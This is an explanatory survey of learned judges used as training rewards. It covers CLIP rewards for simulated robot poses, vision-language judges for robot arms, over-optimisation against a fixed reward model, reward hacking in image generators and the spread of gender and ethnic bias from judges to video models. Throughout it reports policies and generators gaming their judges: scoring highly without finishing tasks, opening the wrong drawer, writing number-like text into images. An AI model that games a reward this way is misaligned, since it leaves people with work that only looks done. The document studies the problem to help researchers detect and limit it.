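The plain CLIP score is higher for the standing robot because of the floor, and setting α = 0.5 reverses the order. But the line comes from only two sentences and may not capture everything that matters. A robot that has toppled over with its knees bent could have the same p as a kneeling one and differ only in q, so with α = 1 both would get the same reward. Rocamonde and colleagues therefore treated α as a setting to tune, and found that most intermediate values worked better than 0 or 1.

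### CartPole and MountainCar

Rocamonde and colleagues first tried two standard tasks. In CartPole, the policy moves a cart to keep a pole balanced on it. An episode normally ends when the pole falls, so any positive reward would teach the policy to keep it up. They removed this rule so that the policy could learn to balance the pole only from CLIP's reward. That reward was highest with the pole upright, and the policy succeeded every time for most values of α.

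In MountainCar, a car has to reach the top of a hill. The usual graphics are a plain line drawing, and with them CLIP's reward was roughly highest at the top but too uneven elsewhere to learn from, so training failed. With realistic textures on the hill and the car, the trained agent reached 100 per cent success for most values of α. CLIP was trained mainly on ordinary web images, which probably explains why it handled the line drawing poorly.

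### Eight poses for a humanoid

The main experiment used a simulated humanoid and the plain CLIP score, with α = 0. The policy reached 100 per cent success on five of the eight tasks: kneeling, sitting in the lotus position, standing up, raising both arms and doing the splits. Its success rate was 64 per cent for hands on hips and 0 per cent for crossed arms and for standing on one leg.

The simulation's appearance affected success here too. With the simulator's original colours and camera, the robot knelt successfully 36 per cent of the time. More realistic textures raised this to 91 per cent, and a better camera position raised it to 100 per cent.

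Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that CLIP could not distinguish crossed arms or hands on hips from ordinary standing, which fits its weakness with spatial relations. The humanoid may be unable to stand on one leg because its feet are round. Goal-baseline regularisation did not solve any of the three tasks, and larger values of α made the results worse.

These percentages come from one author's ratings. For each task, the team trained with four random seeds, took the saved policy with the highest CLIP reward and recorded 100 episodes of 100 steps. The author judged whether the robot held the pose for about 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 steps, and counted 50 or more as a success. The paper gives written criteria for each pose and describes the procedure as basic and possibly biased. A second rater with no stake in the result would have helped most with hands on hips, where the outcome was mixed. The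 percentages also describe the best of several policies, so they do not show how often a single training run would succeed.

### Only the largest CLIP model taught kneeling

The team then trained policies to kneel, using each of four CLIP models of increasing size as the reward. The success rate was 0 per cent with the three smaller models and 100 per cent with the largest, ViT-bigG-14.

To see whether the reward itself changed so abruptly, they compared it with human labels of which images showed kneeling. Their measure was the EPIC distance, which for this kind of task is

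D = √( (1 − ρ) / 2 ),

where ρ is the correlation between the reward and the labels. Perfect agreement gives 0 and no correlation gives about 0.71. The distance fell smoothly as the models grew, although success jumped from nothing to everything. A smooth improvement in a judge may therefore say little about when a policy will start to learn from it.

The paper describes CLIP rewards as "remarkably robust as long as the VLM is large enough" (a VLM is a vision-language model). The training evidence for this comes from one pose, with two random seeds per model. The paper leaves robustness to optimisation pressure for future work and recommends independent monitoring of trained agents.

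### Motion and hidden limbs

Rewarding each image separately suits poses better than movements. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *MVR* that running requires the legs to alternate, but a policy rewarded this way gets the most reward by finding the single pose that best matches "running" and returning to it. They instead score videos from four camera angles, and reduce the judge's influence as the robot's behaviour approaches the best examples so far. They also keep an ordinary task reward, such as one for forward speed.

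Using several camera views also helps with still poses. Cachet, Dance and Sigaud (2024), in *Bridging Environments and Language with Rendering Functions and Vision-Language Models*, tested 256 written tasks on a humanoid and found poses that looked acceptable from one side but badly wrong from another. Averaging the score over several views avoided such poses.

### FuRL and imprecise rewards

A score can favour the right object and still be too imprecise for a robot to learn the task from it. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *FuRL*, call such rewards fuzzy. In their tests with a simulated robot arm, a policy trained to close a window moved its gripper near the window but never touched the handle. Another, trained to open a door, moved the gripper straight to where it would be after opening the door. Both positions look a lot like success in a still image.

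Adeniji, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Language Reward Modulation for Pretraining Reinforcement Learning*, found that such scores rose and fell erratically even while an expert policy completed a task. They used the scores only to encourage varied behaviour early in training, then switched to a true task reward.

FuRL uses both rewards together, giving the judge's score a weight of 0.05 beside a reward of 1 for real success. The judge is LIV, a vision-language model made for robotics. Its own weights stay frozen, but two small trainable networks adjust its image and text embeddings. Their loss for a pair of images is

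max( 0, r(failed) − r(successful) + δ ),

which is zero once the image from a successful attempt outscores the one from a failed attempt by at least δ. A similar term ranks later images in a successful attempt above earlier ones. Until the robot first succeeds there are no such pairs, so FuRL ranks failures by their similarity to a picture of the goal. During this period it also alternates control between the main policy and a second one trained only on real success, which helps the robot to escape from places where the judge's score has trapped it.

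The table gives average success over ten tasks from Meta-World, a collection of robot-arm exercises.

| Training signal | Success |
|---|---|
| Judge's score alone | 0% |
| Real success alone | 37% |
| Real success + frozen LIV | 28% |
| Real success + frozen LIV + second policy | 54% |
| FuRL | 76% |

Training went worse with the unadjusted judge than without it. The second policy and the adjusted embeddings both helped FuRL, but the second policy accounts for more of the gain. With CLIP in place of LIV, FuRL raised success from 38 to 70 per cent. No method solved the peg-insertion task or the pick-and-place task. FuRL also depends on a reliable signal of real success, which Rocamonde and colleagues did not use.

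### Newer judges still reward failed attempts

Recent judges are usually language models that take a video of the attempt as input. Although they locate objects in still images much better than CLIP does, they continue to make serious mistakes in robot training.

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models on rating 2,831 robot videos from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect). None was reliable across all robots and scenes. Their own model, RoboReward 8B, had the lowest average error, 0.67 points, compared with 0.81 for GPT-5 and 0.91 for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. They then trained a real robot arm and tested each policy 20 times per task.

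| Source of reward | Moving a toy monkey | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Human | 75% | 90% |

Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *SOLE-R1*, set a harder test, in which policies started from random movements and tried to learn 40 tasks from the judge's scores alone. The policies succeeded at least 50 per cent of the time on 7 tasks with GPT-5 as the judge, 5 with Gemini and 24 with the paper's own judge, also called SOLE-R1. When policies trained with GPT-5 or Gemini failed, it was mostly because they earned high scores without doing the task. These judges repeatedly gave partial credit when an object was merely close to its target or lined up with it, much like the gripper beside the window handle.

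How often a judge rewards failure depends on the task. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3-VL-8B to detect success. In a task where the robot had to pick up a can and put it in its place, the model marked 26.1 per cent of clips as successful before the robot had finished, often as soon as the robot lifted the can. In a nut-fitting task, a policy collected more and more reward without ever succeeding.

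*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) reports that false successes harm learning more than missed ones. If a judge always counts a lifted can as a success, the policy gets full reward for the easy half of the task and gains nothing by finishing it. A judge that misses three in ten real successes still gives more reward, on average, for finishing than for anything else.

Gumbsch and colleagues therefore had a second model rewrite the judge's instruction, using three demonstrations, and kept the version with the highest value of

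share of failures rejected + 0.01 × share of successes accepted.

For the can, false successes fell from 26.1 per cent to zero, but the share of real successes the judge recognised also fell, from 100 to 68.8 per cent. These figures come from the same clips that guided the rewriting, so the error rate on new attempts may be higher. Policies learned better with the new instructions, including on a real robot. *VLAW* (2026) describes a simpler precaution, counting an attempt as successful only if the judge gives "yes" a probability above 0.8. This also reduced false successes in a check on 40 attempts.

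### Opening the wrong drawer

A rising success rate can hide this problem. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm to open the middle drawer, using rewards from Robometer, a judge built for robotics. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2 per cent, but attempts that failed by opening the upper drawer also rose, by 10.9 points from 14.1 per cent. When the arm was rewarded for actually completing the task, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures hardly changed. RoboReward 8B, the most accurate judge in Lee and colleagues' comparison, had the same effect as Robometer.

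Before training, Robometer's scores averaged 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 for all attempts together. Most failures achieved very little and scored low, so training replaced them with both successes and wrong-drawer failures. The usual accuracy test did not reveal this problem because it pools all failures. A random success outscored a random failure 85 per cent of the time, but outscored a wrong-drawer failure only 54 per cent of the time.

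Some of Robometer's errors were spatial. When Luo, Xu and colleagues changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that had opened the middle one. In a second task, the arm had to stack a bright red cube and ignore a similar one, but Robometer gave higher scores when the cube came from one of the two positions. Training raised wrong stacks from 20 to 69 per cent when the wrong cube was in that position, and eliminated them when the cubes were swapped. The drawer policies showed the same fault on a real robot, where wrong-drawer failures were 24.2 per cent after training with Robometer and 10.0 per cent after training on actual task completion.

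### Does a larger judge solve the problem?

Policies exploited GPT-5 and Gemini even though both are far more capable than the largest CLIP model, so these results do not support the claim that a large enough judge is robust in general. RoboReward 8B, a fairly small model, was a better judge than either, mainly because of its training. When Lee and colleagues trained a smaller version without their added examples of failure, its average error rose from 0.85 to 1.45 points. Schroeder and colleagues likewise found that policies exploited SOLE-R1 more when its robot videos showed only expert attempts.

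The claim may still hold for the poses that prompted it. Kneeling is easy to see in a single image, and few other poses resemble it. The later studies mostly involve handling objects, where a near miss can look almost the same as success. The general models in those studies also date from 2025, and stronger ones have since appeared. But Robometer and RoboReward 8B were new in 2026 and built for this purpose, and neither reliably distinguished the right drawer from the wrong one.

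## What happens when a fixed score is pushed too far

The robot arm trained on Robometer's scores opened both the right drawer and the wrong one more often. When a model is trained against a fixed judge, its true quality typically rises with the judge's score at first, then levels off and falls while the score keeps rising.

Suppose 90 per cent of a generator's pictures are plain, with a true quality of 0.3, 9.9 per cent are good, with a true quality of 0.8, and 0.1 per cent are broken, with a true quality of 0. The judge scores plain and good pictures correctly but gives broken ones a 1. Training multiplies the probability of each kind by exp(λ × judge's score) and rescales the results to add up to 100 per cent, so a larger λ means stronger optimisation.

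| λ | Plain | Good | Broken | Judge's average score | True average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 42% | 56% | 2% | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 5% | 88% | 7% | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| 20 | 0% | 64% | 36% | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| 40 | 0% | 3% | 97% | 0.99 | 0.03 |

Broken pictures score highest, so their share grows fastest from the start, but they are so rare that good pictures account for nearly all of the early gain. A check of the judge on 100 pictures from the untrained generator would probably have included no broken ones.

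### The gold-judge experiment

Measuring this decline with people is expensive because each point on the curve needs many human ratings. In their 2022 study of language models, Gao and colleagues instead used a large "gold" judge with 6 billion weights and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to compare about 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller judges, with between 3 million and 3 billion weights, on those comparisons. They then optimised a language model against a small judge and checked the results with the gold one.

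The simplest way to optimise is best-of-n, which generates n answers and keeps the one that the small judge scores highest. A larger n moves the chosen answers further from what the model usually writes. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures this shift as the average logarithm of the ratio between an answer's new probability and its old one. For best-of-n it is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n,

and the study defines the distance d as its square root. Choosing from 1,000 answers gives a d of about 2.4, and choosing from 60,000 gives about 3.2. The gold score, measured from the starting model's average, followed the curve

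R = d(α − βd),

where α sets the early gain and β sets how fast the judge's errors eat into it. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the gold score is 1.6 at d = 2 and peaks at 2.5 at d = 5. By d = 8 it is back to 1.6, at d = 10 the whole gain has gone, and at d = 12 the answers are worse than the starting model's, with a score of −2.4. These round values are only for illustration. With best-of-n, reaching d = 5 would take about 200 billion answers per question.

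Gao and colleagues chose the formula using runs with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. They fitted a different curve, R = d(α − β log d), for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger d for the same gain, so d cannot be used to compare the two methods. The methods looked much more alike when plotted against the small judge's score instead of d.

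The study included a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Out of 10 answers, the small judge ranked "A sponge" highest, with a score of 0.23, and the gold judge gave it 0.48. Out of 100, the small judge ranked an answer about a tornado highest, with a score of 0.90, but the gold judge gave it −0.34. Single questions do not follow the curve closely, though. Out of 30,000 answers, the small judge ranked a pothole highest, and the gold judge scored it higher than the sponge.

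Increasing the size of the small judges raised the peak gold score. Judges trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Increasing the size of the language model itself from 1.2 to 6 billion weights barely changed the distance at which the gold score peaked.

The study also gives a reason to doubt that random noise in the judge causes the decline. Suppose a judge's score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores 4 points above average is then expected to be only 2 points better than average. The score exaggerates the gain, but answers with higher scores are still better on average. For quality to fall, the judge's errors must become larger or more one-sided as the score rises.

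### What later studies confirmed and revised

The 2022 experiments used models of the GPT-3 generation. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reproduced the results with openly available models. The experimenters had to make a quarter of the training labels noisy to see the decline clearly with best-of-n, because they could not generate enough answers to see it without the noise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods such as DPO, which train on pairs of answers without a separate judge. It measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers. A model can therefore over-optimise against a limited set of preferences even without a judge network.

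The 2022 study found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of data behind the judge. In September 2026 Aouad and colleagues proposed one. In a simplified model with normally distributed quality, they proved that the average gain cannot exceed

σ √( 2 × min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) ).

Here σ is the standard deviation of true quality across possible answers, K is the KL divergence allowed in training, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the chance that any given answer would suit a new prompt. Once K passes the logarithm, further optimisation cannot raise the ceiling, because the comparisons contain no more information about which answers are best. If p is 1, the logarithm is 7.1 for 600 comparisons and 13.3 for 300,000. Collecting 500 times as much data nearly doubles the useful K but raises the ceiling by only 37 per cent.

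They tested this with a gold judge of 70 billion weights and smaller judges of 0.6 to 4 billion. The highest gold score at each data size rose in line with √(log M), which explained 99.2 per cent of the variation for the smallest judge. A plain log M explained 99.0 per cent, too close to tell which formula is right, but the square root fitted significantly better for the two larger judges. The experiments selected or reweighted existing answers and did not train a language model.

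*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained an 8-billion-weight language model to answer medical questions, with GPT-4o mini scoring each answer against a fixed list of criteria. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs 20 times as much, also scored the model's answers to a separate set of questions. Both scores rose at first. Claude's score then peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and fell, while GPT-4o mini's climbed to 72 per cent. In a second run, on science questions, Claude's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak. A constant bias in either judge could explain a gap between the scores, but not why one rose while the other fell.

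The rise and fall in true quality also depend on which outputs the judge gets wrong. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) compares two judges in a model small enough to calculate exactly. Each judge's largest overestimate is 0.9. One judge makes its errors on rare, bad outputs. Optimising freely against it raised true quality from 0.31 to about 0.67 and then lowered it to 0.40. This is over-optimisation by Aouad and colleagues' definition but not by *GARDO*'s stricter one, because the result is still better than no training. The other judge makes its largest error on an output that is already common. Even a limited form of optimisation against that judge lowered true quality to 0.04.

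### Image content lost under DDPO

The decline is often visible in image generators. Black and colleagues used DDPO to train Stable Diffusion 1.4 on several scores, including the image's file size after JPEG compression. When they rewarded small files, the generator first removed the background and smoothed the subject. Rewarding large files produced sharp edges and fine noise. Rewarding the LAION aesthetic score turned photographs into artistic drawings, which fits their observation that the aesthetic predictor's highest-rated training images were mostly artwork.

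On the project's website, Black and colleagues report that training on every one of the objectives eventually destroyed any meaningful image content. The run that rewarded large files ended in pure noise. The measurement was accurate here, since noise compresses badly, but the score did not depend on whether the picture showed an animal.

The vision-language judge LLaVA failed in a different way. For prompts that asked for a number of animals, LLaVA described the picture and a program measured how similar the description was to the prompt. The generator learned to write text resembling the number into the image. One picture showed eight turtles under the words "sixx ttutttas", and lettering of this kind led LLaVA to describe the image as having the right number.

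Black and colleagues had no general way to prevent over-optimisation, so they looked through the saved versions of each generator and used the last one from before the images began to deteriorate. In a separate run, they trained on ImageReward with four prompts and used the aesthetic predictor as a held-out judge. The predictor's score for one prompt, "four wolves in the park", began to drop within 25,000 scored images. They did not consider this over-optimisation severe.

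### What held-out judges miss

In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a generator on the CLIP score alone and tracked its scores from three other judges. Two were their own earlier models, ICT for text match and HP for appearance. The table shows the percentage change from the original generator's scores.

| Judge | After 100 steps | 200 steps | 300 steps | 400 steps |
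|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (used in training) | +0.03 | +3.40 | +6.56 | +7.27 |
| ICT | 0.00 | +0.26 | +4.45 | +6.16 |
| HPS | 0.00 | −0.08 | −2.58 | −2.78 |
| HP | 0.00 | −0.05 | −1.00 | −4.38 |

HPS and HP did not rise at any of these points, so the early period of shared improvement is common but not guaranteed. In the last 100 steps, the CLIP score rose only 0.7 points while HP fell another 3.4. ICT rose almost as much as CLIP, so it did not reveal the decline. Its agreement with CLIP is weak evidence of improvement because it started as a copy of CLIP.

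Judges not used in training can also miss a problem that is obvious to a viewer. In *GRPO-Guard*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with Flow-GRPO on each of three rewards separately, without a KL penalty, and scored the results with three such judges.

| Reward used in training | Score on that reward | HPSv2 | ImageReward | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
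| None | – | 0.293 | 1.06 | 3.31 |
| GenEval (objects, colours, positions) | 0.63 → 0.94 | 0.236 | 0.85 | 3.05 |
| Legible text | 0.58 → 0.94 | 0.274 | 0.82 | 3.07 |
| PickScore | 21.5 → 23.1 | 0.329 | 1.40 | 3.46 |

The held-out scores fell for the generators trained on GenEval and on legible text. In the text run, lettering took up more and more of the picture until little else remained. All three held-out scores rose for the generator trained on PickScore, but Wang and colleagues found that it drew nearly the same face from different starting noise and distorted the proportions of bodies. The judges score one picture at a time, so the repeated face could not lower their scores. That does not explain why the scores rose despite the distorted bodies, which were visible in single pictures.

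### Four ways to train Janus-Pro

The most detailed comparison of judges is *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, by Yunqi Hong and colleagues. They trained Janus-Pro, a model that both interprets and generates images, in versions with 1 and 7 billion weights. Each run lasted about 3,000 steps and used one of four rewards: the human preference score HPS, the object detector Grounding DINO, a vision-language model fine-tuned to decide whether an image matches its prompt, or HPS and the detector together. They tracked each run with eight measures.

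| Reward used in training | Scores that rose | Scores that fell | Typical images |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | HPS, aesthetic score | Object detection, match to prompt | Vivid, oversaturated colours |
| Object detector | Object detection | HPS, aesthetic score, image quality | Plain scenes centred on the objects |
| Vision-language judge | Match to prompt | HPS, aesthetic score, image quality | Plain scenes centred on the objects |
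| HPS + detector | HPS and object detection, moderately | No clear fall | Still oversaturated |

The measures collapsed shortly after step 1,200 of the HPS run, and the published curves stop there. Three broader measures, PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward, did not rise steadily under any of the rewards. Combining HPS with the detector made training more stable, but the colours remained unrealistic because HPS still dominated.

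All four rewards led to pictures with malformed objects, including bent tennis rackets, people with extra limbs and a human body with a bear's head. To test whether the judges penalised such faults, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images, each with one picture that people had marked as free of artifacts and one they had marked as flawed. A judge gets 1 for scoring the clean picture higher, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for scoring the flawed one higher, so guessing would average 0.5.

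| Judge | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| Object detector | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| Vision-language judge | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| DeQA (image quality) | 104 | 0 | 98 | 0.51 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| MANIQA (image quality) | 80 | 0 | 122 | 0.39 |
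| Added artifact judge | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |

Scorers with similar accuracies can have different problems. The detector usually gave both pictures the same score, but when the scores differed, it was right in 46 of 59 cases. HPS always gave the two pictures different scores but was right only about half the time. The aesthetic predictor gave the flawed picture the higher score in 118 of 202 pairs, more than chance would normally produce.

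Although the training produced malformed objects, it also improved some results. On WISE, a benchmark in which GPT-4o rates images for consistency with the prompt, realism and beauty, the smaller Janus-Pro improved under all four rewards. HPS raised its overall score from 0.278 to 0.359. With HPS, the larger model's overall score fell from 0.469 to 0.451, and its realism score fell from 0.547 to 0.475. No other combination of model and reward lowered the overall score. During training, FLUX had likewise lost abilities that the weaker Stable Diffusion 1.4 never had.

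### An added judge for artifacts

Hong and colleagues built their artifact judge, ArtifactReward, without training a network. They took Qwen2.5-VL-7B and about 200 generated images labelled as clean or flawed. The starting question asked whether the image contained any unrealistic artifacts. An automatic procedure then improved the wording:

1. The model answers the question for the labelled images.
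2. A language model receives some of the mistakes, suggests what is wrong with the question and writes new versions.
3. The program scores each version by how much probability it gives to the correct answers.
4. The best versions go into the next round.

One of the resulting questions tells the model to look for irregular lighting, badly placed objects and blending errors, and to ignore deliberate artistic style. The judge's score is

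p_no / (p_yes + p_no),

where p_yes and p_no are the model's probabilities for answering that there are artifacts or that there are none. If these are 0.2 and 0.6, the image scores 0.75. For one prompt, about rubber-soled shoes and a wooden chair, HPS gave 0.329 to the clean picture and 0.336 to the flawed one, while the artifact judge gave them 0.75 and 0.27. Its overall accuracy of 0.80 is a fair estimate only if the 202 test pairs were separate from the images used to improve the question.

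The next table gives WISE scores without and with the artifact judge added to the training reward.

| Reward used in training | Realism, 1B model | Overall, 1B model | Realism, 7B model | Overall, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.355 | 0.278 | 0.547 | 0.469 |
| HPS | 0.452 → 0.576 | 0.359 → 0.380 | 0.475 → 0.661 | 0.451 → 0.488 |
| Object detector | 0.410 → 0.555 | 0.329 → 0.382 | 0.517 → 0.630 | 0.469 → 0.494 |
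| Vision-language judge | 0.475 → 0.560 | 0.370 → 0.396 | 0.580 → 0.636 | 0.485 → 0.512 |
| HPS + detector | 0.481 → 0.577 | 0.379 → 0.401 | 0.570 → 0.647 | 0.516 → 0.523 |

Realism improved in every run. The gains in overall score were smaller, partly because realism makes up only a fifth of it. Adding the artifact judge to HPS lowered the smaller model's beauty score from 0.612 to 0.547, as one would expect if the colours became less exaggerated. On a second benchmark most runs improved slightly, but the larger model trained on HPS and the detector did not. All these scores come from other AI models, so they do not show how much better people would find the images.

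ArtifactReward is itself a fixed judge, and it already scored the flawed picture higher in 39 of the 202 pairs. Training a generator for longer could make such high-scoring flawed pictures more common. The improved question includes an instruction to ignore deliberate style, so a generator might also learn to make malformed objects look like a deliberate style.

### Three causes of over-optimisation

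A judge can fail because its score does not depend on a property that matters, because the score rewards the wrong property, or because the outputs of the model being trained no longer resemble the judge's training data.

When the score does not depend on a property, training on that score does nothing to preserve it. The detector's 143 ties are an example, since a bent racket scores the same as a straight one. Damage occurs when changes that raise the score also alter the ignored property, as in the two-pixel example. *GARDO* shows this with a reward for legible text. The generator wrote the requested words on a storefront but added noise and blurred the background, neither of which affected the reward.

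A judge that favours the wrong property does harm more directly, because every update pushes the model towards the mistake. HPS rewarded vivid colour so much that the pictures looked unnatural, and LLaVA counted written words as animals. These errors can matter early in training if the model already produces what the judge overrates. In the exact model in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, true quality can be close to zero after limited optimisation.

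The remaining cause is that the model's outputs move away from the kind of data the judge was trained on. Gao and colleagues give the example of a judge that learns to reward length because the longer answers in its training data were always better. This works until the model starts writing answers far longer than any in that data. They expected this to be the main reason for the decline in their experiments. *GARDO* makes the same argument about image judges such as ImageReward and HPSv3, which learned from a finite set of human choices and are reliable only for similar images. The noise pattern that lowered FID while visibly spoiling every picture is probably another example, since Inception was trained on ordinary photographs.

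Ba and colleagues offer another explanation. Some prompts allow higher scores than others, but the usual loss, C − score, has the same constant C for all of them. The problem is that this loss has no stopping point, not that the constant is shared, since the constant has no effect on the gradient. Once a prompt's images reach the highest score a good image can get, any further rise has to come from the judge's errors.

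They also argue that judges that predict human choices less accurately are easier to exploit. In their test, CLIP predicted 60.3 per cent of choices correctly, HPS 72.9 per cent, ICT 87.6 per cent and HP 88.5 per cent. However, the test data included detailed images that the team ranked first by design, which favours ICT and HP. Testing a judge on existing images can reveal the first two causes if the test includes the relevant flaws, but it cannot rule out the third, because the images that would expose it may not exist until someone trains a generator against the judge.

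## How a judge's social biases reach the trained model

A judge may wrongly favour a picture because of who appears in it. If people choose pictures of men more often than pictures of women, a preference model trained on their choices may score pictures of men higher, and a generator trained on those scores may produce more pictures of men. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) traces this chain from human choices to judges to a video generator.

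### From human choices to judges

Cai and colleagues started with the human choices used to train two judges, HPDv2 for HPSv2.0 and Pick-a-Pic for PickScore. They took pairs in which one image showed a man and the other a woman, and counted which one people had chosen for each activity. In HPDv2, people chose men more often for 18 of the 26 activities with usable pairs. In Pick-a-Pic, they chose women more often for 11 of 18. If men and women were equally likely to lead in each activity, men would lead in at least 18 of 26 about 4 per cent of the time, and women would lead in at least 11 of 18 about 24 per cent of the time, so the lean towards women in Pick-a-Pic could easily be chance.

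Images of white people made up 43 per cent of the preferred images in HPDv2 and 40 per cent in Pick-a-Pic. These figures would indicate a preference for white people only if they appeared in a smaller share of the images on offer.

To test the judges, Cai and colleagues used the generator FLUX to make pictures of men and women from seven ethnic groups doing 42 activities, with 100 pictures for each combination. Each judge scored the pictures against a prompt that left out gender, such as "An East Asian person is baking cookies". The judge's gender score is its average score for pictures of men minus its average for pictures of women, measured in standard deviations.

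The gender score for generated videos is on a different scale:

gender score = (videos of men − videos of women) / (videos of men + videos of women)

For a video model, the bias score runs from −1, when every video shows a woman, to 1, when every video shows a man. At a score of 0.60, men appear in 80 per cent of the videos. For a judge, a bias score of 0.60 means that its ratings for pictures of men are on average 0.6 standard deviations higher than for pictures of women, and the score can exceed 1.

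All three preference models are based on CLIP, which had a gender score of −0.07. HPSv2.0 scored 0.60, which fits the choices in HPDv2. HPSv2.1 and PickScore scored −0.10 and −0.12, and neither score was significantly different from CLIP's.

### Two judges trained to favour men or women

HPSv2.0 and PickScore differ in many ways besides their treatment of gender, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of that treatment. Cai and colleagues therefore trained two judges from the same CLIP model on the same pictures. For each activity and ethnic group, they paired every picture of a man with every picture of a woman, which gave 42 × 7 × 100 × 100 = 2.94 million pairs. They labelled the man's picture as the preferred one in every pair for one judge, and the woman's picture for the other. Both judges also trained on about 538,000 pairs of images without faces.

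They then tuned copies of a fast version of the video model VideoCrafter2 for 200 steps each, sending the judge's gradient back through the video frames. The test prompts named an ethnic group and an activity but not a gender. Three vision-language models labelled the person in 16 frames of each video and decided by majority vote. On a sample of 400 videos, their gender labels correlated with human labels at 0.89.

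| Judge used for tuning | Judge's gender score | Video model's gender score | Share of men in the videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.80 | 90% |
| Trained to favour men | 1.53 | 0.96 | 98% |
| HPSv2.0 | 0.60 | 0.91 | 96% |
| HPSv2.1 | −0.10 | 0.23 | 61% |
| PickScore | −0.12 | 0.37 | 69% |
| Trained to favour women | −0.74 | 0.31 | 65% |

The two purpose-built judges provide the best evidence because they differ only in the gender favored in their labels. Unless the two training runs diverged by chance, that difference caused the gap between 0.96 and 0.31.

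The direction of a judge's preference carried over to the video model in all five runs, but its size did not. HPSv2.1 was almost neutral, yet it moved the video model further than the judge trained to favour women. One possible reason is that a small preference can have a large effect if the optimisation is strong enough. The simplified model of training in the previous section multiplies the probability of each kind of output by exp(λ × judge's score). If 90 per cent of videos show men before training and the judge scores women 0.1 higher, the share of men falls to 77 per cent when λ is 10 and to 55 per cent when λ is 20.

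A run with a neutral judge would have helped to separate the effect of gender preference from other causes. Cai and colleagues chose not to train one, arguing that it would reinforce the video model's existing lean towards men, but their own result for HPSv2.1 makes this doubtful. Some of the change may have come from other things that HPSv2.1 rewards, or from the ordinary videos also used in tuning, whose captions mentioned women slightly more often than men.

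Results from released video models are less clear. T2V-Turbo, a version of VideoCrafter2 tuned on HPSv2.1 and two video judges, had a gender score of 0.83, compared with 0.76 for VideoCrafter2. This tuning raised the share of men, whereas tuning on HPSv2.1 alone lowered it. The other judges or the training procedure may have outweighed the effect of HPSv2.1.

Tuning also made the depicted person more consistent within each video. With HPSv2.0, the share of videos with the same gender label in every sampled frame rose from 89 to 98 per cent. Cai and colleagues argue that smoother videos make a skewed set of people look more natural, so the skew is harder to notice.

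### Mixed results for ethnicity

For the ethnicity test, the prompts mentioned only "a person". Cai and colleagues measured how far each group's share of the videos was from an equal share:

deviation = group's share − equal share

With seven groups, an equal share would be 14 per cent, but several groups never appeared, so many cells in the results are empty. Each model's published deviations add up to zero across the groups that did appear, so the equal share must have been one divided by the number of those groups. This baseline changed from model to model, so the deviations are not comparable. Adding the baseline back to the deviation for White people gives their actual share.

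| Judge used for tuning | Groups listed | Equal share | Deviation for White people | Share of White people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 25% | 0.64 | 89% |
| HPSv2.0 | 2 | 50% | 0.37 | 87% |
| HPSv2.1 | 2 | 50% | 0.43 | 93% |
| PickScore | 5 | 20% | 0.68 | 88% |

The shares differ by about ten videos out of 420. That is too small a difference to support either the sharp fall in White over-representation that the deviation under HPSv2.0 suggests or the reinforcement described in the paper's summary. The paper also reports a large fall in Latino representation under HPSv2.1, but the figure it gives, −0.4352, is the change in the gender score for Latino people. No judge changed overall ethnic diversity by a statistically significant amount. Since about nine in ten people in the videos were White before tuning, the experiment is a weak test of whether a judge's ethnic preferences carry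 over to the trained model.

### Optimising an image's starting noise

Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, found much larger changes in race with a different method. They kept the generator's weights fixed and used the judge's gradient to adjust the random noise ε from which it makes an image:

new ε = old ε + step size × gradient of [ K(ε) + w × J(G(ε)) ]

Here G is the generator, J is the judge's score for the prompt, w is the weight on that score, and K keeps the noise close to ordinary random noise. They repeated this for 100 steps with three generators that make an image in one step.

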